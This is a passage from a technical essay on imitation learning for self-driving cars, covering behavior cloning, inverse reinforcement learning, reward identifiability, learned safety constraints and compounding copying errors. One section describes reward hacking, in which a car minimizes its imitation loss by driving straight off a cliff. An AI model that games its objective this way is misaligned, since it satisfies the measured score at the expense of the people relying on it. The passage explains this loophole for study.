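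The guarantee is also only relative to the expert, and a perfect copy shares the expert's faults. A copy that rarely disagrees with the expert can't score much lower or much higher than the expert does. If the expert averages 5,900 points and the gap is at most 360, the copy's average is between 5,540 and the maximum of 6,000. The argument doesn't provide an absolute standard, such as a highest acceptable number of crashes.

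### Where preferences come back in

Cloning removes the reward function, but engineers still have to choose an expert, a set of recordings, an error measure and a set of observations. Each choice affects how the copy drives, and engineers can easily make any of them without noticing that it involves a judgment about good driving.

The most visible choice is who serves as the expert. NVIDIA told its drivers to be attentive but otherwise to drive as usual, which in effect treated usual driving as good enough. Drivers may not agree. The Stanford chapter *Imitation Learning* mentions an experiment in which people demonstrated good driving in a simulator and afterwards judged their own driving too aggressive, so a system that copied them would have driven more aggressively than they thought right.

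Every loss above is an average over the recorded decisions, so the choice of recordings determines how much each situation counts. If 1% of the recorded decisions take place at junctions, junctions get 1% of the weight, however dangerous they are. A team that records twice as many junctions roughly doubles that weight. This has the same effect as doubling a term in a reward function, although it looks like a logistical decision. Leaving out recordings of bad driving is sensible, but it is also a judgment about what good driving is.

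The error measure matters most when the copy cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the road, and half the recorded drivers steer 10 degrees to the left of it while the other half steer 10 degrees to the right. A copy that outputs a single angle has to settle on one:

| Copy's action | 0-1 loss | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees left | 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
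| Straight ahead, into the branch | 1 | 10 | 100 |

All the drivers agreed that the branch should be avoided. On the same data, however, hitting it gives a lower squared error than steering around it, the same absolute error, and a higher 0-1 loss.

Policies that can represent several good actions avoid this averaging. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), by Google's robotics group, tested policies that score how well each possible action fits the observation and choose the best fit. These often outperformed policies trained on squared error. On one set of tasks with human demonstrations, they matched or beat leading reinforcement learning methods that learn from recorded data, even though those methods also had rewards to learn from. This is good evidence that demonstrations alone can contain a lot of information, and that training with the wrong error measure can lose some of it.

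Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes a more troubling case. A person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only if it takes ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. A slow success matches none of the person's attempts, while a failure matches 5% of them. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time, even though the person wants a slow success. The any-reward guarantee still holds but is uninformative, because the robot disagrees with the person in at least 95% of attempts. Foster and colleagues mostly exclude such cases by assuming that the expert's policy is among those the copy can learn. That assumption is reasonable for a car copying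 another car, but not for a heavy truck copying recordings of hatchbacks, because the truck needs far longer to stop.

Even a well-chosen loss can be a poor guide to when training should stop. The usual practice is to stop when the loss on held-out data begins to rise. Park and Levine trained simulated robot arms on thousands of artificial demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. In two of their tasks, policies at that point performed substantially worse than they did at the end of training, when the held-out loss was much higher. The squared distance between the robot's actions and the demonstrated ones tracked success more closely, but it leveled off while success continued to improve. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which a very low disagreement rate is sufficient for good performance but not necessary. But engineers therefore have to watch the policy act to know which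 version to keep, and they need a definition of success to judge what they see.

The choice of observations is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a driver hears a siren and pulls over, but the copy has cameras and, to save money, no microphone. The recordings then show a driver pulling over for no visible reason, and no amount of training will teach the copy when to do it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which cloning matches the expert's performance exactly. Roughly, nothing that the copy can't observe may influence both the expert's action and the outcome. When that condition fails, the copy can perform worse than the expert however well it learns to imitate. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a limit on the imitation gap with a separate term for what the expert knew and the copy can't work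 out from its own history. This term remains even when the copying error is zero. Park and Levine list the strong influence of input features among the puzzles of cloning that larger data sets do not necessarily remove.

### Is the loss a hidden reward?

A skeptic could object that behavior cloning does have a reward, because minimizing a loss is the same as maximizing its negative. Researchers have made this objection precise for language models, where training on sample answers is behavior cloning with words as actions.

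*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the update for this kind of training with the update used in reinforcement learning, and *GFT* (2026) derives the connection between them. Let a* be the expert's action in state x, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers. Then

∇ log π(a* | x) = average over a ~ π of [ 1{a = a*} × 1/π(a | x) × ∇ log π(a | x) ]

The left side is the step that reduces the log-loss. The right side describes trial and error. The policy tries an action a, receives a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's and 0 if it doesn't, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions. The factor 1/π(a | x) gives more weight to actions the policy rarely tries, so if it chooses the expert's action once in 100 attempts, that one success counts 100 times. *GFT* therefore describes supervised copying as a "degenerate" form of reinforcement learning.

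The equation is correct, and the skeptic is right that the loss encodes a preference for matching the expert and nothing else. The fallen branch example shows that different ways of measuring a match can favor very different driving. But this "reward" differs from the ones in the previous section because it measures only agreement with a person and has no term for collisions or progress. The compensating factor also depends on the policy's current behavior, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action.

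More importantly, the copy's actions in cloning don't affect the situations it is scored on during training. The recordings fix those in advance, so the copy can't raise its score by steering towards easier ones. *SQIL* (2019), by contrast, gives a reward of 1 for taking the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else, much like the reward in the equation, but lets the learner act and maximize its total reward over time. After a mistake, this learner has a reason to return to familiar states, because it can get reward only there. Plain cloning provides no such reason.

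When the copy's actions affect which states it is scored in, the loss can have loopholes, just as a reward can. Ross and Bagnell describe a car learning to drive along the edge of a cliff by a method that compares it with the expert in whatever states the car reaches. If the car drives straight off the cliff, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. The car could therefore achieve a low error by leaving the road at once. This is reward hacking, with a loss in place of the reward. Ordinary cloning doesn't have this loophole because it scores the copy only on recordings of the expert, who never drove off the cliff.

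A different version of the objection starts from the finished policy. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) shows how to take a cloned policy and calculate a reward for which it is already the best policy, under an objective that also favors staying close to some default behavior. Up to a scaling constant, the reward for an action is

r(x, a) = log[π(a | x) / p(a | x)]

where p is the default. If a copy brakes for a pedestrian with probability 0.99 and accelerates with probability 0.01, and the default treats both equally, braking earns 0.68 and accelerating earns −3.9. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) applies the method to large robot policies, using the calculated reward to improve them through further practice.

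A cloned policy implies a reward, though nobody chose it. The reward for accelerating reflects how rarely the policy accelerates, not what would happen to the pedestrian. If the policy was cloned from a reckless driver, reckless driving is optimal under the reward it implies.

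## Inferring the reward from the expert's behavior

A cloned policy implies a reward, but that reward only restates what the policy does. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to find the reward the expert was pursuing, which would still apply in situations where copying the expert's actions would fail. For example, a lorry that copies a hatchback's braking stops too late, but it will brake sooner if it is trained to stop short of the traffic ahead.

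Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of their reasons for inferring a reward was that it often describes behavior much more compactly than a policy does. A policy has to specify an action for every situation, but a few aims may explain all of those actions.

### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. They assumed instead that a designer can list what matters, even if nobody can say how much each item matters. Each item is a feature, a number that the computer can calculate from the state, such as 1 if the car is touching another car and 0 if it isn't. The reward is a weighted sum of the k features, with unknown weights w:

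r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_kφ_k(x) = w·φ(x)

Let μ(π) be the list of feature totals that a policy collects over a drive, averaged over chance. The total reward is then

J(π) = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ slightly, so that the distance between the two lists is at most ε, then

|J(πᴱ) − J(π̂)| = |w·(μ(πᴱ) − μ(π̂))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(πᴱ) − μ(π̂)‖ ≤ ε

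The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds if the weights have a length of at most 1. We can assume this because scaling a reward down doesn't change which policy is best. Abbeel and Ng also count later steps less, but the proof is the same.

Suppose the expert spends 300 seconds of a drive in the right lane and 10 seconds too close to the car ahead, while the copy spends 297 and 14. The distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so their scores differ by at most 5 points under any weights of this size.

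The bound for cloning covered every reward with a limited total, while this one covers only rewards built from the chosen features. But the copy no longer has to agree with the expert on individual decisions. It can change lanes a second later and still match the expert's features perfectly. Behavior that the features leave out doesn't affect the match. If they cover only lanes and collisions, a copy can match them exactly while braking hard enough to hurt its passengers.

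To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and training on it:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

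The procedure provably ends after a limited number of rounds, and the number of demonstrations it needs provably depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The designer can then watch the resulting policies and pick one, or mix them by drawing one at random before each drive. A mixture can match the expert on average but still be unsatisfactory to a passenger, because individual drives may differ from the expert's. For example, a car that drives half its trips at 30 kilometres an hour and half at 70 has the same average speed as an expert who always drives at 50.

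Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated highway, where one of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The "nice" driver avoided all collisions, and the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five styles. It does not assume that collisions are bad, and it gave them a weight of −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one.

The nice copy matched its demonstration closely, but it was in a collision about 0.01% of the time, while the demonstrator never was. That is about a tenth of a second of collision in every 17 minutes of driving. This rate is far too dangerous for a real road, but it barely changes the averages.

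### Choosing among the matches

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching is ambiguous. Many mixtures of policies have the same averages, and many weights explain the same policy, including weights of zero. To choose among the mixtures, they used the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to paths that match the expert's averages, they take the one that expresses no further preference. Where each action has a certain outcome, it has the form

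P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The expert can therefore make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely.

Training compares the expert's averages with the model's. If taxi drivers average six miles of interstate per trip and the model predicts four, the weight on interstates goes up. Training ends when the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

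Predicting those averages requires knowing where each action leads. Behavior cloning didn't require this, because the factors describing the world dropped out of its loss. Ziebart and colleagues had a map of the roads around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments, and over 100,000 miles of recordings from 25 taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% when they predicted the fastest route.

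In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional later used the same principle to control a real car. Their program proposes 50 to 150 paths for the next few seconds, a filter discards those it classifies as unsafe, and a small network scores the rest. With so few candidates, Z is a short sum, so the team could train the network directly on recordings.

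Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behavior. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in zones where the test required it. These distances are much too short to compare safety. In a simulation with recorded traffic, removing the time-to-collision feature raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. Although the network had learned from hundreds of hours of people avoiding collisions, it still needed an engineer to decide that time to collision matters.

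### Replacing the features with a second network

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered an unrestricted reward, as if every combination of state and action had its own feature. They proved that inferring such a reward and then training on it produces a policy that visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does. Matching the expert exactly is impractical because a limited set of recordings leaves out most situations. They therefore trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's.

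The discriminator estimates the probability D(x, a) that state x and action a came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner's reward is −log D(x, a), which is about 0.1 when D is 0.9 and 2.3 when D is 0.1. The learner acts, the discriminator trains on the new behavior, the learner adjusts its policy to increase its reward, and the cycle repeats. As in *SQIL*, the learner is rewarded for returning to states like those in the demonstrations after a mistake.

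Ho and Ermon tested adversarial imitation learning on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavior cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, Reacher. But the adversarial learner needed about as much interaction with the environment during training as reinforcement learning had needed to produce the experts. For a car, that much trial and error requires a simulator that models how other road users respond.

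| Method | Features chosen by hand | Needs besides demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | Nothing further | A policy |
| Feature matching | Yes | Repeated reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator | Policies and the weights behind them |
| Maximum entropy | Yes, in both driving systems above | A map, or a program that proposes paths | A reward and a probability for each path |
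| Adversarial imitation | No | As much interaction as reinforcement learning | A policy |

Adversarial imitation doesn't leave behind a useful reward. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator's best output is D = 0.5 everywhere. Every action then gets the same reward, 0.69, so a second car trained on that reward would learn nothing.

### Many rewards for the same behavior

A constant reward is consistent with any behavior, and it is not the only wrong reward that can fit. Imagine a road with two positions, the lane on the left and the shoulder on the right. At each step the driver chooses left or right, and the car is on that side at the next step. The driver always chooses left. Three rewards explain this:

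| Reward | In lane, choose left | In lane, choose right | On shoulder, choose left | On shoulder, choose right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For being in the lane | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| For choosing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every policy is equally good under the constant reward, including always choosing left. An observer can rule this reward out by assuming that the driver chooses better actions more often than worse ones, because under a constant reward the driver would then choose left and right equally often.

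The other two rewards are much harder to tell apart. Choosing left puts the car in the lane one step later, so their totals over a whole drive differ by at most one point, whatever the policy. Watching the driver on this road, for however long, won't show which reward the driver cares about. But on a road with the shoulder on the left, a car trained on the lane reward chooses right, while one trained on the left reward spends the whole drive on the shoulder.

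Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy, assuming an expert who chooses noisily in this way:

r(x, a) = λ log π(a | x) + v(x) − γ × (average of v at the next state)

The number λ describes how noisy the expert is, and γ, slightly below 1, is the weight of a reward one step later. The function v can be anything. The example has four unknown rewards, but the driver's behavior gives only two numbers, the probability of choosing left in each state, so the two values of v remain free. Setting both to zero gives, up to a constant, the reward calculated from a cloned policy in the previous section.

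*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem showing that this limit remains however rich the recordings are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as positions and steering angles. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possible rewards by assuming that the true one has a simple structure, such as having mostly zero entries, so its method works only if that assumption is right.

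Watching the same expert in a different environment is more promising. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. In the example, a driver who starts choosing right when the lane is on the right evidently cares about the lane. Full identification may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments transfers even when part of it remains unknown.

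Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. It first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain and collects the next demonstration where it would be most informative about them. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The approach suits driving simulators, where road conditions are easy to change but a skilled driver's time is limited. It assumes that the designer knows the right features and how noisy the expert is, although a moderate error about the noise causes only a proportionate loss.

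### Separating aims from mistakes

All these results assume that the expert mostly chooses well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and captures the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not infer R, because for any reward and any behavior, some planner turns that reward into that behavior.

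A driver who brakes for pedestrians may want to avoid hitting them and act accordingly. But the same braking would come from a driver who wants to hit them and always does the opposite of what would achieve it, or from one who wants nothing and brakes by fixed habit. Observing the driver on a second road does not show which explanation is correct, because all three can predict the same behavior there.

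Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not identify the driver's real aims. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that measure, the fixed habit with a reward of zero is among the simplest explanations, since it needs little more than a description of the behavior. The driver who gets everything backwards is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the aim and the planner takes only a few extra instructions. A realistic explanation must also describe human errors such as misjudging speed and giving in to impatience, so it is probably longer than the fixed habit. The argument about the realistic explanation is informal, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language. The basic point that behavior alone cannot separate aims from mistakes doesn't depend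 on that argument or on the choice of language.

Inference therefore needs an assumption about how people make errors. The maximum-entropy method assumes that errors are random and that serious ones are rare, but systematic errors violate this assumption. If most drivers follow too closely every day, the method will infer that they like following closely. It would likewise have inferred that the people in the experiment mentioned earlier liked driving aggressively, although they judged their own simulated driving too aggressive.

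Several rewards can explain the same expert behavior. This does little harm while a car drives where its experts drove, because every reward that fits their behavior leads to the same driving there. It matters when engineers use the inferred reward to drive somewhere new or to outperform the expert, which are the main reasons for inferring one. Engineers can narrow the choice with assumptions, some of which are hardly controversial, such as that drivers don't want to hit pedestrians. But with each assumption, they are specifying part of what good driving is themselves.

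### Learning limits from safe drives

Ho and Ermon ask why anyone who only wants to act like the expert should infer a reward. A car that stays on familiar roads has little need for one. Inferring a reward helps when the same aim calls for different actions, as with the lorry, or a road with the shoulder on the other side. Even then, the features must include what matters, and the demonstrations must determine the parts of the reward that are relevant to the new situation.

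In ordinary traffic, drivers also have different aims. One wants to turn left, another right, and some are in a hurry. A new car learning from them should pick up the limits they share, such as keeping their distance. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that infers such limits without knowing what any driver was trying to achieve.

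CoCoRL assumes that every demonstrator is safe and that each hidden limit puts a ceiling, ξ, on some weighted sum of feature totals, c·μ(π) ≤ ξ. Suppose driver A spends 60 seconds of an average trip at high speed and 5 seconds close to other cars, and driver B spends 10 and 30. If a new policy's totals lie on the line between theirs, with a share q of A and 1 − q of B, then

c·μ(π) = q × c·μ(A) + (1 − q) × c·μ(B) ≤ qξ + (1 − q)ξ = ξ

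The new policy therefore respects the limit, although nobody knows c or ξ. The same argument works for any number of drivers and limits. Engineers can then give the car a new task and search for the best policy whose totals lie between those of the demonstrators. A car that spends 60 seconds at high speed and 30 close to others falls outside this range. Each figure occurs in a safe driver's trips, but the combination may be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues prove that the demonstrations cannot justify a larger range, because any policy outside it would violate some set of limits that all the demonstrators satisfy.

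An ordinary inferred reward can't always ensure that the optimal policy obeys a rule. Suppose a rule lets a car use a fast bus lane on at most half its trips. The best permitted policy uses the lane on exactly half of them, chosen at random. A reward can make that policy optimal only if using the lane and avoiding it score the same, but then using it on every trip, which breaks the rule, is optimal too.

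Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, using demonstrations from a program instead of people. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new car had to go straight. In another, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers and the new car among very aggressive ones. Every policy CoCoRL found within the permitted range was safe. When it found none, the car stood still before the intersection and earned no reward. With about 200 demonstrations, the policies also scored well on their tasks.

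Cars using inferred rewards usually avoided crashes in these tests, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles, especially on new tasks. An idealized form of imitation, which reused the demonstrators' own policies, did better than CoCoRL in familiar conditions, but it did much worse on the new task and was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

The guarantee limits averages over many trips, so it does not rule out a dangerous trip offset by milder ones. Someone must also choose the features and judge that the demonstrators were safe. The exact guarantee assumes that each demonstrator's averages are known perfectly. When engineers estimate them from recordings, a policy may exceed a limit by some tolerance, and making the tolerance ten times smaller takes 100 times as many recordings. For a tolerance of one death in 18 million drives, roughly the American rate, the formula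 requires more than 100 trillion recorded drives from each demonstrator. The formula overestimates the recordings needed when an event never occurs in the data, but without further assumptions no method could establish such a rate from a few hundred safe drives.

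## How small copying errors grow when the copy is in control

The guarantee for cloning assumes the worst case, in which the copy loses every remaining point after its first disagreement with the expert. Whether this happens depends on how the copy acts in the situation its mistake created. If a car drifts 30 centimetres to the right and the expert never drifted, the recordings don't show how to steer back.

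As Ross and Bagnell point out, this distribution shift violates the usual assumption of supervised learning that the training examples and later inputs come from the same source. A copy that errs once in 100,000 decisions on the expert's drives may err at every decision on the roadside, and its training error does not reflect this. Errors can then compound, because a small one leads to a less familiar state, where the copy makes a larger one.

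Theorists have proved that the resulting imitation gap can grow with the square of the horizon, that it need not grow at all, and that it can grow exponentially. These results are compatible because the theorists held different things fixed. The exponential result applies to actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles.

### Growth with the square of the horizon

If each step earns at most one point, the gap is at most H² × e, where e is the copy's error rate on the expert's drives. Ross and Bagnell showed that this bound can't be improved in general, and Foster and colleagues note that an example with three states is enough to show this.

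For a car, the three states could be a starting point, the lane and the verge. The expert steers from the start into the lane, stays there and earns a point at every step. The copy also drives perfectly in the lane, but at the start it steers onto the verge with probability H × e. The expert would steer back from the verge at once, but the copy has no recordings from the verge to learn from, so it carries straight on and earns nothing.

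On the expert's drives, the copy can err only at the first of the H decisions, so its error rate is (H × e)/H = e. Its average loss is

(H × e) × H = H² × e

With 6,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 100,000, the car ends up on the verge in 6% of drives and loses an average of about 360 points per drive. If the drive is twice as long and the error rate stays the same, a wrong start is twice as likely and loses twice as many points, so the average loss rises to about 1,440 points.

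The expected loss still grows with the square of the horizon when errors can come at any point in the drive. If the copy has the same chance e of leaving the lane at every step, it loses half the drive on average when it leaves. Averaged over all drives, the loss is about 180 points per drive.

If the copy can instead return to the lane within five seconds, each mistake loses at most 50 points. An average drive contains 0.06 mistakes, so the average loss is at most about 3 points. Doubling the length of the drive only doubles this loss, so the quadratic growth comes from failing to recover.

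### Longer drives without more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues hold the number of recorded drives fixed instead of the error rate. In the example, the copy learns from n recorded starts, one per drive, how to begin a drive. It learns this equally well whether the rest of the drive lasts ten minutes or an hour, so the chance of a wrong start depends on n and not on H.

A counting argument shows why this holds more generally. Suppose the expert is deterministic and training chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Consider a candidate that disagrees with the expert at least once in more than a share q of drives. The chance that it nevertheless matches the expert throughout n recorded drives is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that any such candidate does so is therefore at most

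N × (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ N × exp(−q × n)

Setting the right-hand side to a small probability of failure, δ, gives

q = log(N/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, a copy that matches the expert on every recorded drive disagrees with the expert on at most a share q of new drives. Its average total reward is then at most R × q below the expert's, where R is the largest possible total reward. The share q does not depend on the horizon, and is about 0.18% with a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded drives and δ = 1%.

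This version requires a copy that matches every recording exactly. For training on the log-loss, Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound:

J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ 8 × R × log(2N/δ) / n

The log-loss has a worse constant but tolerates imperfect training. If training on the 0-1 loss stops slightly short of the best policy, the shortfall can again grow in proportion to H.

The older analysis multiplies two worst cases that can't occur together. The bound R × H × e is exact when each bad drive contains a single error that ruins it. But with n recordings, the error rate can be as high as about 1/n only if the copy makes an error at every step of each bad drive. Those H errors together cause a loss of at most R, whereas the bound counts a loss of R for each one.

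The horizon drops out only under certain conditions:

- The total reward must stay bounded as drives get longer. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the gap grows in proportion to H, though not to its square.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. With a separate policy for each decision, log N grows with H, and the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a point.
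- The candidates must include the expert's policy. Otherwise some error remains however much data there is, and the horizon can multiply it.
- The expert must be deterministic if every step earns a point. With a variable expert, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the horizon.

The formula also gives only a weak guarantee for a large network. If a network has a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, log N is about 11 million, and the bound is uninformative until there are more than about 11 million recorded drives. Networks usually learn from far less data than the bound implies, so the formula is better evidence about the effect of the horizon than about how many drives to record.

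Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged walker, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. The experts were trained networks that always took their preferred action. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, so it was capable of representing the expert's policy. The team varied the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total the same. The gap between expert and copy hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data.

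Two other tasks did get harder with length. In one, a toy car moved forward through a grid and changed lanes to avoid obstacles, and copies of the expert driver did slightly worse on longer roads. In the other, a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and the gap between copy and expert grew clearly with length. Foster and colleagues think this happens because the expert's policy becomes more complex as the task gets longer, and the weights of their expert networks support this. Another hour on the same motorway is probably like Walker2d, while an hour that adds a town centre and snow is more like the bracket task. At ten decisions a second, even the longest test would cover only 50 seconds of driving.

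### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Like the earlier guarantee, the horizon-free bound isn't useful for exact steering angles, even with more data. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner with n exact samples of a smooth curve can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still differ from the curve almost everywhere. Sorting the angles into bins leaves a rounding error, which can also grow.

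With continuous actions, the important question is whether the system shrinks small errors or enlarges them. If a 1-centimetre error grows by 5% at each step, after 100 steps it is

1 cm × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 cm

At ten decisions a second, the car is 1.3 metres off course after ten seconds. The formula gives 173 metres after 20 seconds, though the car would have hit something long before then. To stay within 10 centimetres for 20 seconds, the first error would have to be smaller than six thousandths of a millimetre. Collecting more demonstrations can't keep up with this growth, because the largest allowable first error halves with every 14 additional steps.

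Now suppose the copy adds a fresh 1-centimetre error at every step, but existing errors shrink by 5% per step. The total is at most

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 cm

It never exceeds 20 centimetres, however long the drive lasts.

Control theorists call the second kind of system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same system with slightly different starting states and actions. For some C of at least 1 and some ρ below 1, the difference between the runs after t steps is at most

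C × [ρᵗ × (initial difference) + sum over earlier steps k of ρᵗ⁻ᵏ × (difference in actions at step k)]

The 20-centimetre example has C = 1 and ρ = 0.95. Some systems are stable without feedback, so errors die out even if the controller carries out a fixed list of actions. Others, such as a broom balanced on a hand, are stable only under the expert's control, because the expert corrects errors as they appear.

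If the system is stable under the copy's control, errors don't compound badly, and the gap between the copy and the expert is at most a fixed multiple of the total copying error on the expert's drives. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the system can be unstable under the copy's control even when it is stable both under the expert's control and without any feedback.

Their theorem applies to smooth, deterministic copies, whose actions never change abruptly as the state changes. It also covers copies that add the same random noise in every state. In some stable systems, the recordings allow a copying error as small as ε on the expert's drives, but the worst-case error once such a copy is in control is at least proportional to

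1.05ᴴ × ε

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is.

The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't interact further with the system. It also covers algorithms that receive the true reward, so writing down the missing reward would not solve this problem. The recordings lack information about how the system responds to actions the expert never took.

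### Two systems with the same recordings

The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has two quantities, y and z, which should stay at zero. At every step, the controller adds a correction u to y and a correction v to z. With round numbers, the pair looks like this:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next y, before correction | 1.2y + 0.3z | −0.95y + 0.3z |
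| Next z, before correction | −0.3y + 0.6z | 0.6z |
| Expert's correction u | −1.2y − 0.3z | 0.95y − 0.3z |
| Expert's correction v | 0.3y | 0 |

Both systems are stable without correction, and each expert removes an error in y in one step. In the recordings, however, y is always zero. Both experts then choose u = −0.3z and v = 0, and z shrinks to 60% of its previous value at each step, so nobody could tell from the recordings which system produced them.

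The copy's response to z is correct, but its response to y is a guess. Near zero, a smooth policy is almost a straight line, so its correction is u = a × y − 0.3z for some number a. The next y is (1.2 + a) × y in system 1 and (−0.95 + a) × y in system 2. The best compromise is a = −0.125, because any other a is worse in one of the systems. It multiplies the error by 1.075 at each step in system 1 and by −1.075 in system 2, so in both systems a 1-centimetre error grows to about 14 metres in 100 steps.

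Making no correction would be safe in both systems. In system 1, y would grow by 20% a step on its own, but a positive y pushes z down, and z then pulls y back. The copied response to z cancels that pull, so accurately copying the expert where there are recordings removes what kept the system stable outside them.

This simple pair also needs a source of error in y, since without an error there is nothing to enlarge. In the full proof, some drives start in a separate region where the expert's actions follow a complicated curve. A limited number of recordings can't determine the curve exactly, so the copy leaves that region with a small error in y.

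Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations on the system from their proof. As they trained a plain cloned policy on squared error, its error on held-out recordings fell while its control of the system got worse. Random actions led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system was stable and the random errors died out. They designed this system to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often real systems behave this way. Foster and colleagues found no such growth over 500 steps in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

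### Ways to escape exponential growth

The proof relies on the copy being smooth, having no memory and using the same randomness everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues show how dropping any one of these restrictions can help, using a simpler example with a single error:

next error = ±1.05 × error + correction

The sign is fixed, but the copy has no information about whether it is positive or negative. A smooth copy therefore has the same problem as before, because a correction that cancels the error under one sign more than doubles it under the other.

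A copy that keeps track of time can apply both corrections in turn. If the first is wrong, a 1-centimetre error grows to 2.1 centimetres, and the second correction then removes it. A copy with memory can compare its last action with the result to determine the sign. Even a copy without memory or randomness can succeed if it switches between the two corrections according to the size of the error, but its actions then change abruptly between nearly identical states.

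The copy could also choose between the corrections by tossing a coin at every step. The chance that the error remains after ten tosses is only one in 1,024, but by then it has grown to almost 17 metres. This is a poor choice for a car because it replaces frequent moderate errors with rare, enormous ones.

Two other methods can prevent exponential error growth without changing the type of policy. If engineers know how the system responds to actions, they can restrict training to policies that keep it stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation. Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings are varied enough to cover the states around each normal one. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the copying error then grows by a factor proportional to the horizon H, rather than exponentially.

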